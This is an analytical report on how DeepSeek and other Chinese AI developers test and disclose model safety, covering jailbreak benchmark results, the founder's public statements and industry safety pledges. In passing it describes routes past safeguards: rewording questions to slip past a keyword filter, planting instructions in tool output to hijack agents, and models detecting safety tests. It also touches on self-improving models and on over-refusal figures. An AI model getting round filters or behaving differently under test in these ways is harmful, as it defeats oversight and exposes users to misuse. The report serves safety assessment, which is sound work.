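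The first tests used six public benchmarks on subjects such as social bias, scams, violence and excessive refusal. With risk control, R1 averaged 95.0%, slightly better than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94.6%) and OpenAI's o1 (93.6%). Without it, R1 averaged 85.9%. The whole drop comes from HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had used, where R1 scored 89.3% with risk control and 35.0% without it. Claude scored 83.3% on HarmBench and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 83.0%.

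R1 scored 35% on HarmBench, a safety test. Copyright can explain only part of the low score, because only about a quarter of HarmBench's text tasks concern it. DeepSeek nonetheless blames copyright, since R1 would write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked. The score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the model's written reasoning, so much of the harmful material was probably in the reasoning, which anyone who runs the model can read.

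DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects plus English translations, for a total of 1,120 questions. To test jailbreaks, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with texts from a collection of 2,232. A version of GPT-4o graded each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample it agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, plain question | Refused, with jailbreak |
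|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

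DeepSeek judged both GPT-4o and R1 without risk control "relatively unsafe" on plain questions. In the main text of its paper, it describes R1's built-in safety more mildly, as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is fair for plain questions, where the two models are only three points apart, but with a jailbreak, R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

The safety report also overstates R1's performance on illegal and criminal behaviour. DeepSeek writes that R1 did exceptionally well, but this is true only with risk control, which reduced unsafe answers to 6.6%. Without it, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions on that subject, the worst result of any model in the comparison.

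DeepSeek attributes the jailbreak results to open models running on other people's computers without a risk control system, but its own figures don't support this as the main cause. Qwen2.5 is also an open model, and it did about as well as GPT-4o. V3 started from the same base model as R1 and gave unsafe answers less than half as often under a jailbreak. R1 differs from V3 in its later training, much of which taught it to reason, so that training probably caused most of the increase in unsafe answers. DeepSeek had the figures to see this, though the report doesn't draw the conclusion.

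The low figure for R1 with risk control, 4.3%, probably makes the system look safer than it is. DeepSeek attached its jailbreak texts to the original questions, so the keyword check could still find the sensitive words. An attacker who rewords the question might get past this check, and then V3 would never review the exchange. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on the *Nature* article, similarly complains that the safety evaluation is very thorough but static, whereas real attackers keep looking for new ways in.

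DeepSeek advised anyone who offers R1 as a service to add a similar risk control system, and published its own review instructions for them to copy. It also acknowledged that sharing models openly "introduces potential risks of misuse", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The advice is sensible for an honest business, but it does nothing about someone who downloads R1 to misuse it. By the time the paper came out, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone.

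All this looks a lot like a deliberate choice in favour of openness. A developer that made this choice would be frank about the weakness, protect its own service and make users responsible for downloaded copies. There are also signs that DeepSeek favoured helpfulness. In another test, in 50 languages, it gave five points for a safe answer with a warning, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. It criticised o1 for refusing about half of the plain questions and praised Claude for refusing so few. To score models this way, DeepSeek must have considered the drawbacks of refusing and decided that they matter.

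DeepSeek tested R1 in 50 languages, so it cannot use the excuse that it tested only in Chinese and didn't know how the model behaves in English. R1 by itself scored 74.2%, against 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude.

### What DeepSeek knew in January 2025

The paper proves what DeepSeek knew by September 2025. It proves much less about January, when the company released R1.

Much of the testing came after R1's release in January. DeepSeek compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, and collected the scores for four of the six public benchmarks in April. The January version of the paper was a preprint, and Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added details about safety to it in response to peer reviewers' comments. DeepSeek may not have measured the 85.9% when R1 came out, and might never have done so if the reviewers hadn't asked.

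Some evidence points the other way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a version updated to cover R1, reports that in the final stage of training DeepSeek rewarded the model for safety as well as for helpfulness and correct reasoning. So before January somebody at DeepSeek already regarded harmful answers as a problem and had an automatic way of scoring them. DeepSeek also says it built its in-house test to monitor the model's overall safety, which suggests regular use, but it doesn't say when it first ran the test.

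A developer can train a model to avoid harmful answers without testing how it responds to attacks. In January 2025, DeepSeek most likely knew about jailbreaks in general and had done some safety training, but didn't know how poorly R1 would resist attacks. That would be ignorance caused by not testing its own model. The evidence for this is thin, and an internal jailbreak test of R1 dated December 2024 would overturn it.

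The later releases are harder to excuse. By April DeepSeek was assembling safety comparisons for R1, and in late May it released R1-0528, which CAISI still found easy to jailbreak. V3.1 followed in August, weeks before *Nature* published the paper. Journals settle a paper's contents well before it appears, so DeepSeek almost certainly had its jailbreak results when it released V3.1. We can practically rule out that the company was unaware of the problem by then or had never tested for it. It may still have lacked a good fix, or the computing power to apply one.

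By September 2025, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, very likely knew of the weakness, as did the company's researchers. Security Boulevard notes that he oversaw the paper, which included the safety report describing it.

### Failures the report covers and failures it passes over

DeepSeek's tests cover some dangers much better than others, so its knowledge of jailbreaks doesn't show that it knew about every other risk. The tests measure jailbreaks directly and also cover ordinary requests for help with crime, including cybercrime and drugs, with 20 questions on each subject in each language. The paper acknowledges that people can remove R1's protections by training it further, but doesn't measure how much training that takes. It also gives the example of a jailbroken R1 producing workable plans for making explosives.

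The 28 subjects in the in-house test include marriage ethics, cults and superstition, gambling, and eight kinds of discrimination, but not biological or chemical weapons. The safety report also has no test of agent hijacking or of whether a model resists being shut down. The in-house test is useful for judging whether R1 would embarrass its operator in front of a customer or a Chinese regulator, but not for assessing pathogen risks.

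Some of the gaps are reasonable. People mostly used R1 to answer questions, so hijacking mattered less for it than for models that read email and run programs. DeepSeek may also have tested for some of these dangers without publishing the results. tech360.tv, a technology news site, reports that the company had previously evaluated serious frontier risks. The same article cites Fang Liang, an expert at China's AI Industry Alliance, who said the *Nature* paper gave more "granular" detail about DeepSeek's testing than had been available before. If the report about frontier risks is right, somebody at DeepSeek knew more about severe dangers than the R1 paper shows, though we can't tell which dangers or what the results were.

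Chinese developers have less excuse for not testing agent hijacking as they put more work into agents. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives results on MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, which test how well a model uses a wide range of outside tools. To run such a test, a developer needs an environment where the model reads material from those tools and acts on it. Adding a hijacking test to that environment takes fairly little extra work, because the developer only has to plant an instruction in the material and check whether the model follows it. Z.ai is in a similar position. *GLM-5* (2026) describes new methods for training the model on long tasks in changing environments to improve its planning and self-correction.

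A developer that didn't test for hijacking in 2026 could hardly claim that it had no way to do so, though it could claim that its engineers were too busy. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's, and Graylin and colleagues count the engineering time that such work takes among the burdens of the chip shortage. Developers may have been less able to test for dangerous help with biology, because a good test needs people who know the subject, and a company made up mostly of programmers may not have any.

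Clement Neo thinks the difference is mainly one of effort. He co-founded Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory that tested whether models recognise safety tests. In The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, he contrasts Western labs such as Anthropic, which have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk, with Chinese labs that have concentrated on ability benchmarks. Neo is judging the labs' priorities from outside. His view is plausible, but a lab may concentrate on ability because it has weighed the dangers and discounted them, or because it has never looked at them closely.

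### Not publishing and not testing

R1 was unusual in having a detailed safety report. SemiAnalysis counted 857 releases through September 15, 2026, and found a matching safety result for only 31 (3.6%). The count covers Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, according to China Economic Review. Only nine of the 31 results were out by launch, and the other 22 came after the model was already available. Of the remaining releases, 813 had no safety disclosure and 13 had some safety information but no result that clearly belonged to the model.

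These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem. Nine companies can't have produced 857 flagship models in less than six years, so many of the releases must be smaller or specialised versions. A percentage of releases gives these minor variants as much weight as R1. SemiAnalysis also counted only Chinese companies. The leading American labs would probably do better in a similar count, but the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure at xAI and Meta as well as at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The nine results at launch also cover a period that mostly predates Tencent's system card for Hy4 and Z.ai's safety review of GLM-5.3.

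More importantly for the question of motive, the count covers only published results, and SemiAnalysis itself allows that companies could have run tests privately. A lack of published results can be misleading. DeepSeek had been collecting detailed safety results for R1 since at least April 2025 but still had not published them that summer.

A developer that publishes no safety results may have run no tests, found poor results, or found good results and had little reason to publish them. If customers choose a model for its price and coding scores, a good safety result gains the developer very little, while a bad one gives journalists and regulators something to quote. Silence is stronger evidence of missing tests or poor results in markets where buyers care about safety, because a company there would want to publish a good result.

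Some Chinese developers also leave out details that have nothing to do with safety. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades what AI companies disclose. Its *DeepSeek Transparency Report* finds that the company's account of V3's training data doesn't distinguish between data it gathered from the web itself and data it took from existing collections. When a company leaves out ordinary details like these, a missing safety result is weaker evidence that it is hiding something.

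DeepSeek apparently published a safety report of roughly a dozen pages because the *Nature* referees asked about safety. The referees also asked whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, which it denied. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, said that without a norm of sharing this kind of information, it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks. It would be useful to know how quickly DeepSeek answered the safety questions. If it had results within days, it had probably already run the tests and not published them, rather than running them because the referees asked, as would be likely if it took months.

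The 813 releases without any disclosure surely include some that the developer never tested and some whose bad results it withheld. We can't tell from the count how many of each there are.

### What other researchers in China had found

Developers could learn that Chinese models have weak safeguards without running their own tests. Many researchers in China had been finding this in Chinese-language work, some of them for years. According to ChinAI, SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese group that ranks language models, published its first safety benchmark in September 2023, more than a year before R1.

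Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, tested DeepSeek's models in early 2025. They knew that foreign security companies had reported serious weaknesses in R1. Because most of that work was in English, they built a Chinese-language test from the categories in China's national safety standard for generative AI. In a follow-up study, they tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, found safety deficiencies, and retrained the R1 series to correct them. They chose to retrain the finished models on examples of good answers because this takes much less time and computing power than changing the original training.

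Within months of R1's release, a team at the telecoms company China Unicom had begun fixing the models' safety problems with a standard and fairly cheap method. This is evidence against the view that DeepSeek didn't know how to improve R1. But the team focused mostly on discrimination, violations of approved values and infringements of people's rights. Success there wouldn't show that the same method makes a model refuse dangerous biology questions or resist a determined jailbreaker.

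Other Chinese research dealt more directly with frontier risks. A study of roughly 100 pages by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, concluded that the study's concerns and results were much like those of Western labs, despite the differences between the two political systems. If so, Chinese researchers as a group probably know about the dangers that worry Anthropic or OpenAI and don't consider them a foreign preoccupation.

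Concordia AI, which later tested V4 Pro for DeepSeek, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). CAICT has extended its safety benchmark to AI agents. A ChinAI roundup includes the benchmark's results for the second quarter of 2026 and recommends following it closely.

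### Whether the knowledge reached the people who build the models

A product team may not know what a research institute knows. EconoTimes reports that China's safety research groups are concentrated in universities, so most of the people who write these papers don't decide when a model is released. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety mainly as a compliance duty, so they may not assign anyone to read a 100-page study from Shanghai.

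For jailbreaks, though, the reply doesn't hold for DeepSeek. The tests in its safety report come largely from the international research literature. One uses attacks that Anthropic had collected while testing a model, and another, HarmBench, also comes from outside China. Whoever assembled the report knew this research and how to apply it to DeepSeek's own models, so the company had this knowledge, in a paper that carries its chief executive's name.

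It had probably reached DeepSeek's competitors too. Chinese developers follow each other closely. *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, compares the new model's coding with that of Moonshot's K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work in 2025 that used its kind of training on language models. Engineers who train reasoning models at Moonshot or Z.ai have almost certainly read about R1, but many of them will have read the January preprint for its training methods and may never have opened the safety report that came out with the final version.

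Alibaba can plead ignorance less easily than most developers. DeepSeek's safety report lists scores for Qwen2.5 by name, and press coverage of the paper mentioned that both R1 and Qwen2.5 were vulnerable. The Qwen team could hardly have missed a rival's test of its own model in *Nature*. The results were fairly reassuring for Alibaba, since Qwen2.5 gave unsafe answers about as often as GPT-4o under a jailbreak and less often without one. Alibaba could have concluded in good faith that its safeguards were no worse than OpenAI's had been a year earlier.

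Ignorance is a more convincing explanation for weak safeguards against dangerous biology and loss of control. DeepSeek's report has no separate tests for either, China Unicom took its categories from a standard concerned mainly with content, and most Chinese research on these dangers was done outside the companies. A product team at Moonshot or Z.ai in 2025 could have known all about jailbreaks without ever seeing a measurement of how much its own model would help someone grow a pathogen.

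## What DeepSeek's founder has said and left unsaid

DeepSeek's researchers measured how easily R1 gives dangerous answers, but their figures don't show how much the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, cares about the problem. Liang seldom speaks in public. By January 2025 he had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese business outlet Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. One other long statement, a talk to investors, leaked in July 2026. Liang doesn't mention AI safety, misuse or loss of control in any of the three, and nobody asks him about them.

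Liang's silence about the dangers may mean that they don't interest him, but people keep quiet for many reasons. Some of his statements are better evidence of his views than this silence.

### The Waves interviews

Yu Lili first interviewed Liang for Waves in May 2023, when DeepSeek had just got its name and was still hiring its first staff. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于丽丽, 2023), Yu asked about 40 questions, mostly about money, chips, recruitment and why a hedge fund would want to build AI. Waves is a sub-brand of the technology publisher 36Kr, so its readers were probably investors, founders and young engineers DeepSeek wanted to hire.

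Liang said the company's aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and that his motive was curiosity. He suspected that human thought may be a process of weaving language, in which case a language model could develop into something like a human mind, and he wanted to find out. He planned to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even the maker of a small app could afford to use a large model and a few companies would not monopolise the technology. DeepSeek would not build applications or models for a single industry such as finance.

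By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek's V2 model had set off a price war among Chinese developers. In ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Deepseek*, Liang expects AGI in two, five or ten years, and in any case within our lifetimes. He argued for openness in more detail than before. Keeping a model closed protects a company only briefly, he said, because others catch up, so DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that knew how to innovate. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and gained respect, which attracts good researchers. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He also wanted China to contribute to basic research after decades of relying on other countries' work. DeepSeek was still declining to build consumer products and had no short-term plans to raise money.

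Neither interview contains anything about harm from AI. In the English translations, "threat" refers to ByteDance's worry about a cheaper competitor, and "control" appears in a question about how tightly Liang manages his researchers. Liang judged whether a business was worthwhile by whether it made society more efficient, but he didn't say what he would do about a technology that made society both more efficient and more dangerous.

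Two of Yu's questions in 2024 could have led to a discussion of safety: whether DeepSeek would stop releasing its models openly, as OpenAI and Mistral had, and how long AGI would take. A follow-up about misuse would have suited the first answer, and one about human control the second, but Yu asked about fundraising and the future shape of the industry instead.

So the interviews reflect Waves's interests as well as Liang's. But Liang could change the subject, and he repeatedly brought up China's dependence on Western research. If he had been preoccupied with the dangers of AI, he would probably have raised them at some point in 80 questions. They therefore don't seem to have been among his main concerns in 2023 or 2024. This doesn't show that he was unaware of jailbreaks, or that he knew about them and didn't care.

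ChinaTalk also noticed that DeepSeek's mission statement left out safety and the stakes for humanity, and mentioned only unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity. This is slightly better evidence than the interviews, because DeepSeek chose what to say without an interviewer's questions steering it. But the statement is so short that it also leaves out nearly everything else the company does.

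### The investor meeting of 2026

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, puts the round at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion and a state AI investment fund 1 billion. During or soon after the fundraising, Liang met online with a group of investors for about four hours. The meeting was probably in May or June, because he mentioned a model release in late April and another he expected in late June.

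The transcript is unofficial. Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site that published a long Chinese version, warns that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) carried Bloomberg's report. There are reasons to think the meeting was real. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Liang suspended a later funding round partly because he was frustrated by the online reports of his remarks. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* notes that the state-owned outlet Yicai also reported the remarks. This evidence supports the gist of the transcript more than its exact wording.

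The wording is unreliable in places and looks like the output of speech-recognition software. One investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS", which are probably Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy that translated part of the meeting, took the two words for a DeepSeek training program. Sentences trail off, and the version that Sinocism translated covers only a little over three of the four hours. A passing remark about safety could have been lost, but a substantial discussion could hardly be missing from every version and from the press coverage.

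Liang told the investors that the company's goal was AGI and that it had set out with great goodwill towards the world, not to make as much money as possible. As evidence, he said DeepSeek had launched a model at a high price because it feared too much demand, and that staff cheered in the company chat when it cut the price to a quarter of the original. In his account, goodwill means making a good model that everybody can afford.

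Liang now had a business case for openness as well as an idealistic one. He argued that AI will become such a large part of the economy that any company trying to keep all the profit will lose to one that accepts less. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months. Other companies running the same open model can't match those prices, so DeepSeek loses little revenue by releasing the weights. Liang therefore expected even DeepSeek's strongest models to be open. The word he used most often was "restraint," which AI safety advocates also use, but he meant restraint in taking profit and chasing markets.

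He was just as definite about what DeepSeek would not do. It had no plans for video generation, 3D models or world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, because he didn't think they would make AI more intelligent at this stage. He ranked agents for finance or medicine below a coding agent. He hoped DeepSeek wouldn't have to design chips. The company had never seriously competed for consumers, and at one point hadn't even wanted to keep the ones it had.

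The conversation did cover one well-known defect, hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. The investors pointed out that it spoils the user's experience, and Liang agreed. He thought better training could reduce it and that people hadn't put much effort into it. He regarded it as a product problem that DeepSeek would fix but that wasn't a priority.

Liang wanted each model to speed up the building of the next. He told the investors that DeepSeek's models are meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because that is the quickest way to AGI. He saw the next big step as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training as a new employee does. In his view, a model with that ability could eventually do everything people can, including developing its own successor. When one investor asked whether there would be a critical point, Liang said he didn't expect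 one, though he thought progress might become non-linear as AI sped up AI research. Another asked what he would want a self-improving AI to do first, and he answered that it should build the next version of itself and, once it had a body, the next robot.

People who fear loss of control worry about this process, in which models design their successors and humans understand less and less of the work. Neither Liang nor the investors mentioned that worry. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that "the dangers of potential AGI never come up" in four hours, which the Chinese text confirms, and suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of the race. Liang does talk about risk, but he means the risk of not recovering an investment and, above all, the risk of losing his team. One investor called him very responsible, but was referring to how he treats colleagues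 and investors.

### What Chen Deli has said

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, has also talked about these subjects in public. He worked on R1 and on every main version of the company's model from V1 to V4. On his website, he lists himself as a public spokesperson at Nvidia's GTC conference in 2024 and the World Internet Conference in 2025. He also states there that all opinions are his own, so it isn't clear how far he was speaking for the company at either event.

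The GTC talk, in March 2024, was about "decoupling" the values of language models. Chen proposed that developers fix a set of core values in the model and let users set the rest. Somebody at DeepSeek was therefore already thinking about what a model should refuse to do, whatever the user wants. The topic didn't come up in the founder's second Waves interview four months later.

Chen's proposal doesn't show that DeepSeek knew how weak its safeguards were, because a developer can think hard about which values a model should have without testing whether it keeps them under a jailbreak. The proposal is also difficult to combine with open weights, since users can retrain the core values too.

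At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Chen appeared with the heads of five other technology companies. The moderator, Wang Jian, asked him how open release could help AI benefit society more widely. According to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, Chen replied that AI offered more opportunities in the short term but that the risks might be bigger in the long run.

He divided the future into three periods. For the next three to five years, people and AI will have a honeymoon in which each makes the other more productive, and companies should spread the technology as widely as they can. In five to ten years, AI will start to replace workers, and companies should act as whistleblowers by warning the public which jobs will go first. In ten to twenty years, AI may do most jobs and become smarter than people. Companies will then have to be "guardians of humanity", protecting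 human safety at a minimum and helping to rebuild the social order.

Chen then said, without being asked, that he didn't think anyone could slow AI down, because some company would always push ahead. He called himself an optimist about technology and a pessimist about society.

The press took this as the company's position. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* describes it as a stark warning from DeepSeek at a rare public appearance. The warning was mainly about jobs, and Chen did not mention jailbreaks, hacking, or help with biological weapons, all of which were already possible concerns in 2025. Someone who thinks the serious danger is ten or more years away has a reason to focus on access and low prices until then, as Chen recommended. His remarks therefore suggest a different judgement of risk more than ignorance or indifference.

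Chen and Liang agree closely about the technology. Both think that continual learning is the next obstacle and that AI will go on to exceed human abilities. But Chen expects progress to become discontinuous once AI crosses certain thresholds, while Liang expects it to be gradual, which usually leads people to feel they will have more time to react. That might explain why Chen is more alarmed. The difference might also come from the settings, since Chen was discussing society on a stage and Liang was discussing an investment in a meeting.

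### Why Liang might have said nothing

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to test because we know roughly when it stopped being possible. Liang oversaw the September 2025 *Nature* paper, which acknowledges that open release brings a risk of misuse. He said nothing about misuse at the investor meeting the following year, just as he had said nothing about it in 2023 and 2024. Since he kept quiet when he almost certainly knew about the weak safeguards, his earlier silence is not much evidence of whether he knew then.

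Indifference fits all three occasions, but it fits DeepSeek's behaviour less well, since the company had its researchers write a long safety report and later paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro. An indifferent founder could still have approved both, the report because referees asked for it and the assessment because customers or officials might want one. Others at DeepSeek may also take an interest in safety even if he does not.

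Liang was pitching to investors at the meeting, so he had good reason not to discuss how DeepSeek's product might help a poisoner. But he was not a cautious salesman. He told the investors that he didn't aim for the highest profit, that he would happily spend all their money on chips within six months, and that the gap with the United States looked very hard to close. He also mentioned buying chips that don't comply with the rules, and the moderator had to ask everyone not to pass on the sensitive details. Someone that frank about chips was probably not holding back about safety. More likely, it didn't seem relevant or didn't occur to him. However, most of his awkward admissions helped the pitch by presenting him as a researcher whom money doesn't distract, while admitting that DeepSeek's models are easy to misuse would not have helped it.

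Political caution is harder to judge. In China "safety" often means control of information, so a founder who brings it up may end up discussing censorship, and one whom officials consult on policy has more to lose than most. That reasonably explains silence in a published interview. But it is a weak explanation for complete silence about long-run dangers, which Chen raised unprompted at a major conference in China, and it doesn't explain why Liang would be careful about pathogens in a private meeting where he was careless about chips.

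It is also possible that Liang leaves such matters to others. He told the investors that he leads by consensus and has very little power to steer the company. Founders often say this, and one who put up 40% of a funding round himself surely has more influence than he admits. But his claim fits his 2024 description of a company where researchers pick their own problems and can use the training computers without approval. By 2026 he wanted assigned work to take up no more than half of anyone's time.

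Such a company could end up with weak safeguards without anyone deciding to have them. If DeepSeek hires people for their curiosity about intelligence and lets them choose what to study, they will test jailbreaks only if one of them finds the subject interesting. That researcher would need no permission and few chips. If nobody were interested, DeepSeek would be ignorant because it had never tested the model, though Liang's way of running the company would have helped cause that ignorance. This may describe DeepSeek before R1, but it can't describe the company after its researchers had run the tests in the *Nature* paper.

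The three silences are also not independent pieces of evidence. The same journalist conducted both interviews, with similar interests each time, and whatever habit or belief keeps Liang off the subject probably applied on all three occasions. Another interview of the same kind would therefore add very little, whereas a direct question would add a lot even if he refused to answer it.

### The priorities he does state

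Liang may not talk about danger, but he has said a lot about DeepSeek's priorities. He called keeping the team together the company's only core interest and said it could do without everything else. He puts AGI before products, and a model's usefulness to DeepSeek before its usefulness to customers. He admitted that DeepSeek has left many of its products unfinished, which he considered part of its culture. He also said staff don't need to work overtime because the company takes on so little.

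Liang's remarks on openness are more revealing. He told the investors that he saw no necessary benefit in keeping a model closed. He was comparing DeepSeek with ByteDance as a business, so he may have meant only commercial benefits. But closing a model has an obvious safety benefit, because it keeps every user behind the company's filter, and DeepSeek's own tests had shown how much R1 depended on one. Liang also assured the investors that DeepSeek releases the same model it runs itself. The weights may well be the same, but the release doesn't include the filter.

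He said he worries that other companies running DeepSeek's models might get some detail wrong, so that the model performs badly or costs too much to run. He didn't mention misuse, and this is more informative than ordinary silence because he was listing what could go wrong with downloaded copies. But he was speaking to investors who had been asking about competition, so the omission doesn't prove that he has no other worries.

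All these passages support the choice explanation to some extent, since they show a founder who is comfortable neglecting whatever isn't on the path to AGI. They don't show that he put safeguards in that category. In his short answer about hallucination, he acknowledged the defect, said that better training could improve it, admitted that developers hadn't tried very hard, and gave it a low priority. If he had said the same about jailbreaks, there would be little left to argue about. But hallucination is a different kind of failure, and a company might neglect it while working hard to prevent jailbreaks.

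A list of priorities that omits a risk is weaker evidence because we can't tell why the risk is missing. Liang may have considered it and ranked it low, never considered it, or thought it too routine to mention. For example, DeepSeek had urged other companies to copy its filter, but Liang didn't mention the filter in the investor meeting, and an investor who had only the transcript would have guessed that it didn't exist.

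Liang's priorities are more informative alongside what he already knew. Months after the *Nature* paper came out, he spent hours telling investors what DeepSeek would work on next, down to its plans for compilers and data labelling, and safeguards didn't come up. This makes a deliberate choice more likely than ignorance for the models DeepSeek was building in 2026, although the paper is much stronger evidence for that than the transcript. For R1 in January 2025, we have the two Waves interviews and no proof that Liang had seen any test results, so his words fit either explanation about equally well.

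## Pledges and public positions of other Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng didn't mention the dangers of AI in his interviews, but his company, DeepSeek, has signed a pledge about them. On December 24, 2024, it and sixteen other Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments. The other signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and the startup MiniMax. Moonshot did not sign. Some executives have since spoken about catastrophic risk, notably Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai.

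### What the companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. Signatories promise to put a named leader in charge of safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks throughout a model's development and use. They promise that experts will red-team the model before each release or update, testing it as an attacker would. They also promise to protect their data and computer systems, tell the public about a model's limitations and risks, and research frontier safety.

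The testing promise is fairly detailed, but it prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't mention users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could fully keep the promise without testing whether its model will explain how to culture a pathogen. Loss of control appears only as a research topic, in a phrase that covers "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots along with bias and discrimination.

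Z.ai had already signed a stricter pledge in May 2024, when it joined fifteen other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and another Chinese startup, 01.AI, signed in February 2025. The organisers added them to the official list with little publicity, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

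| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming before release, with priority on reliability in fields such as healthcare and finance | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats |
| Limits on release | "Realistic" risk baselines | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and no release if the company can't keep risks below them |
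| Disclosure | Safety measures, model limitations and potential risks | A safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, then public information on how the company applies it |
| Security | Encrypted data, penetration tests, plans for incidents | Protection of unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders |
| Open models | "Appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases | No separate promise |

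The biggest omission from the Chinese pledge is a point at which a company must stop. Seoul signatories, by contrast, must say in advance which risks would be intolerable, and must not develop or release a model if they can't reduce those risks enough.

The Seoul commitments also have loopholes. Each company sets its own thresholds, and the text doesn't mention biological weapons or any other specific danger. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a developer a few months behind the frontier could argue that none of its models qualify.

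The Chinese pledge is more specific than the Seoul commitments on open models. By signing it in 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai acknowledged that open releases need safety measures, so they can't plausibly claim that nobody had thought about the problem. However, the word "appropriate" commits them to very little, since a company could decide that a warning in the documentation is enough.

### The follow-up

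CAICT, the institute that tested Chinese models in late 2024, organised the pledge with the industry alliance. It asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic use for severe risks. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken, although it is not binding.

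CAICT and the alliance published the results at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, listing 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* judged these "relatively generic" and uninformative about individual companies. A revised pledge released at the same time added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk situations, without specifying which ones, and dropped the earlier references to agents and robots. Five more companies joined, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, but Moonshot was still not on the list.

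Concordia AI describes the five newcomers in this second round as joining the original 17 signatories, which include DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second round, but this may mean only that the organisers didn't ask the first signatories to sign again, not that DeepSeek withdrew.

### Convergence, or shared words

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, since some of the wording is identical. Singer sees this as part of a pattern. China often starts a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because ideas that people can trace to Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy there. For example, it launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before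 signing the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, in November 2023.

If the pattern held, more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI soon did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't by November 2025, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025). Singer also concedes that the Chinese pledge has no red lines. Singer suggests that the government may have found them too restrictive when it was relying on AI for economic growth and wanted to reassure companies after an earlier crackdown on the technology industry.

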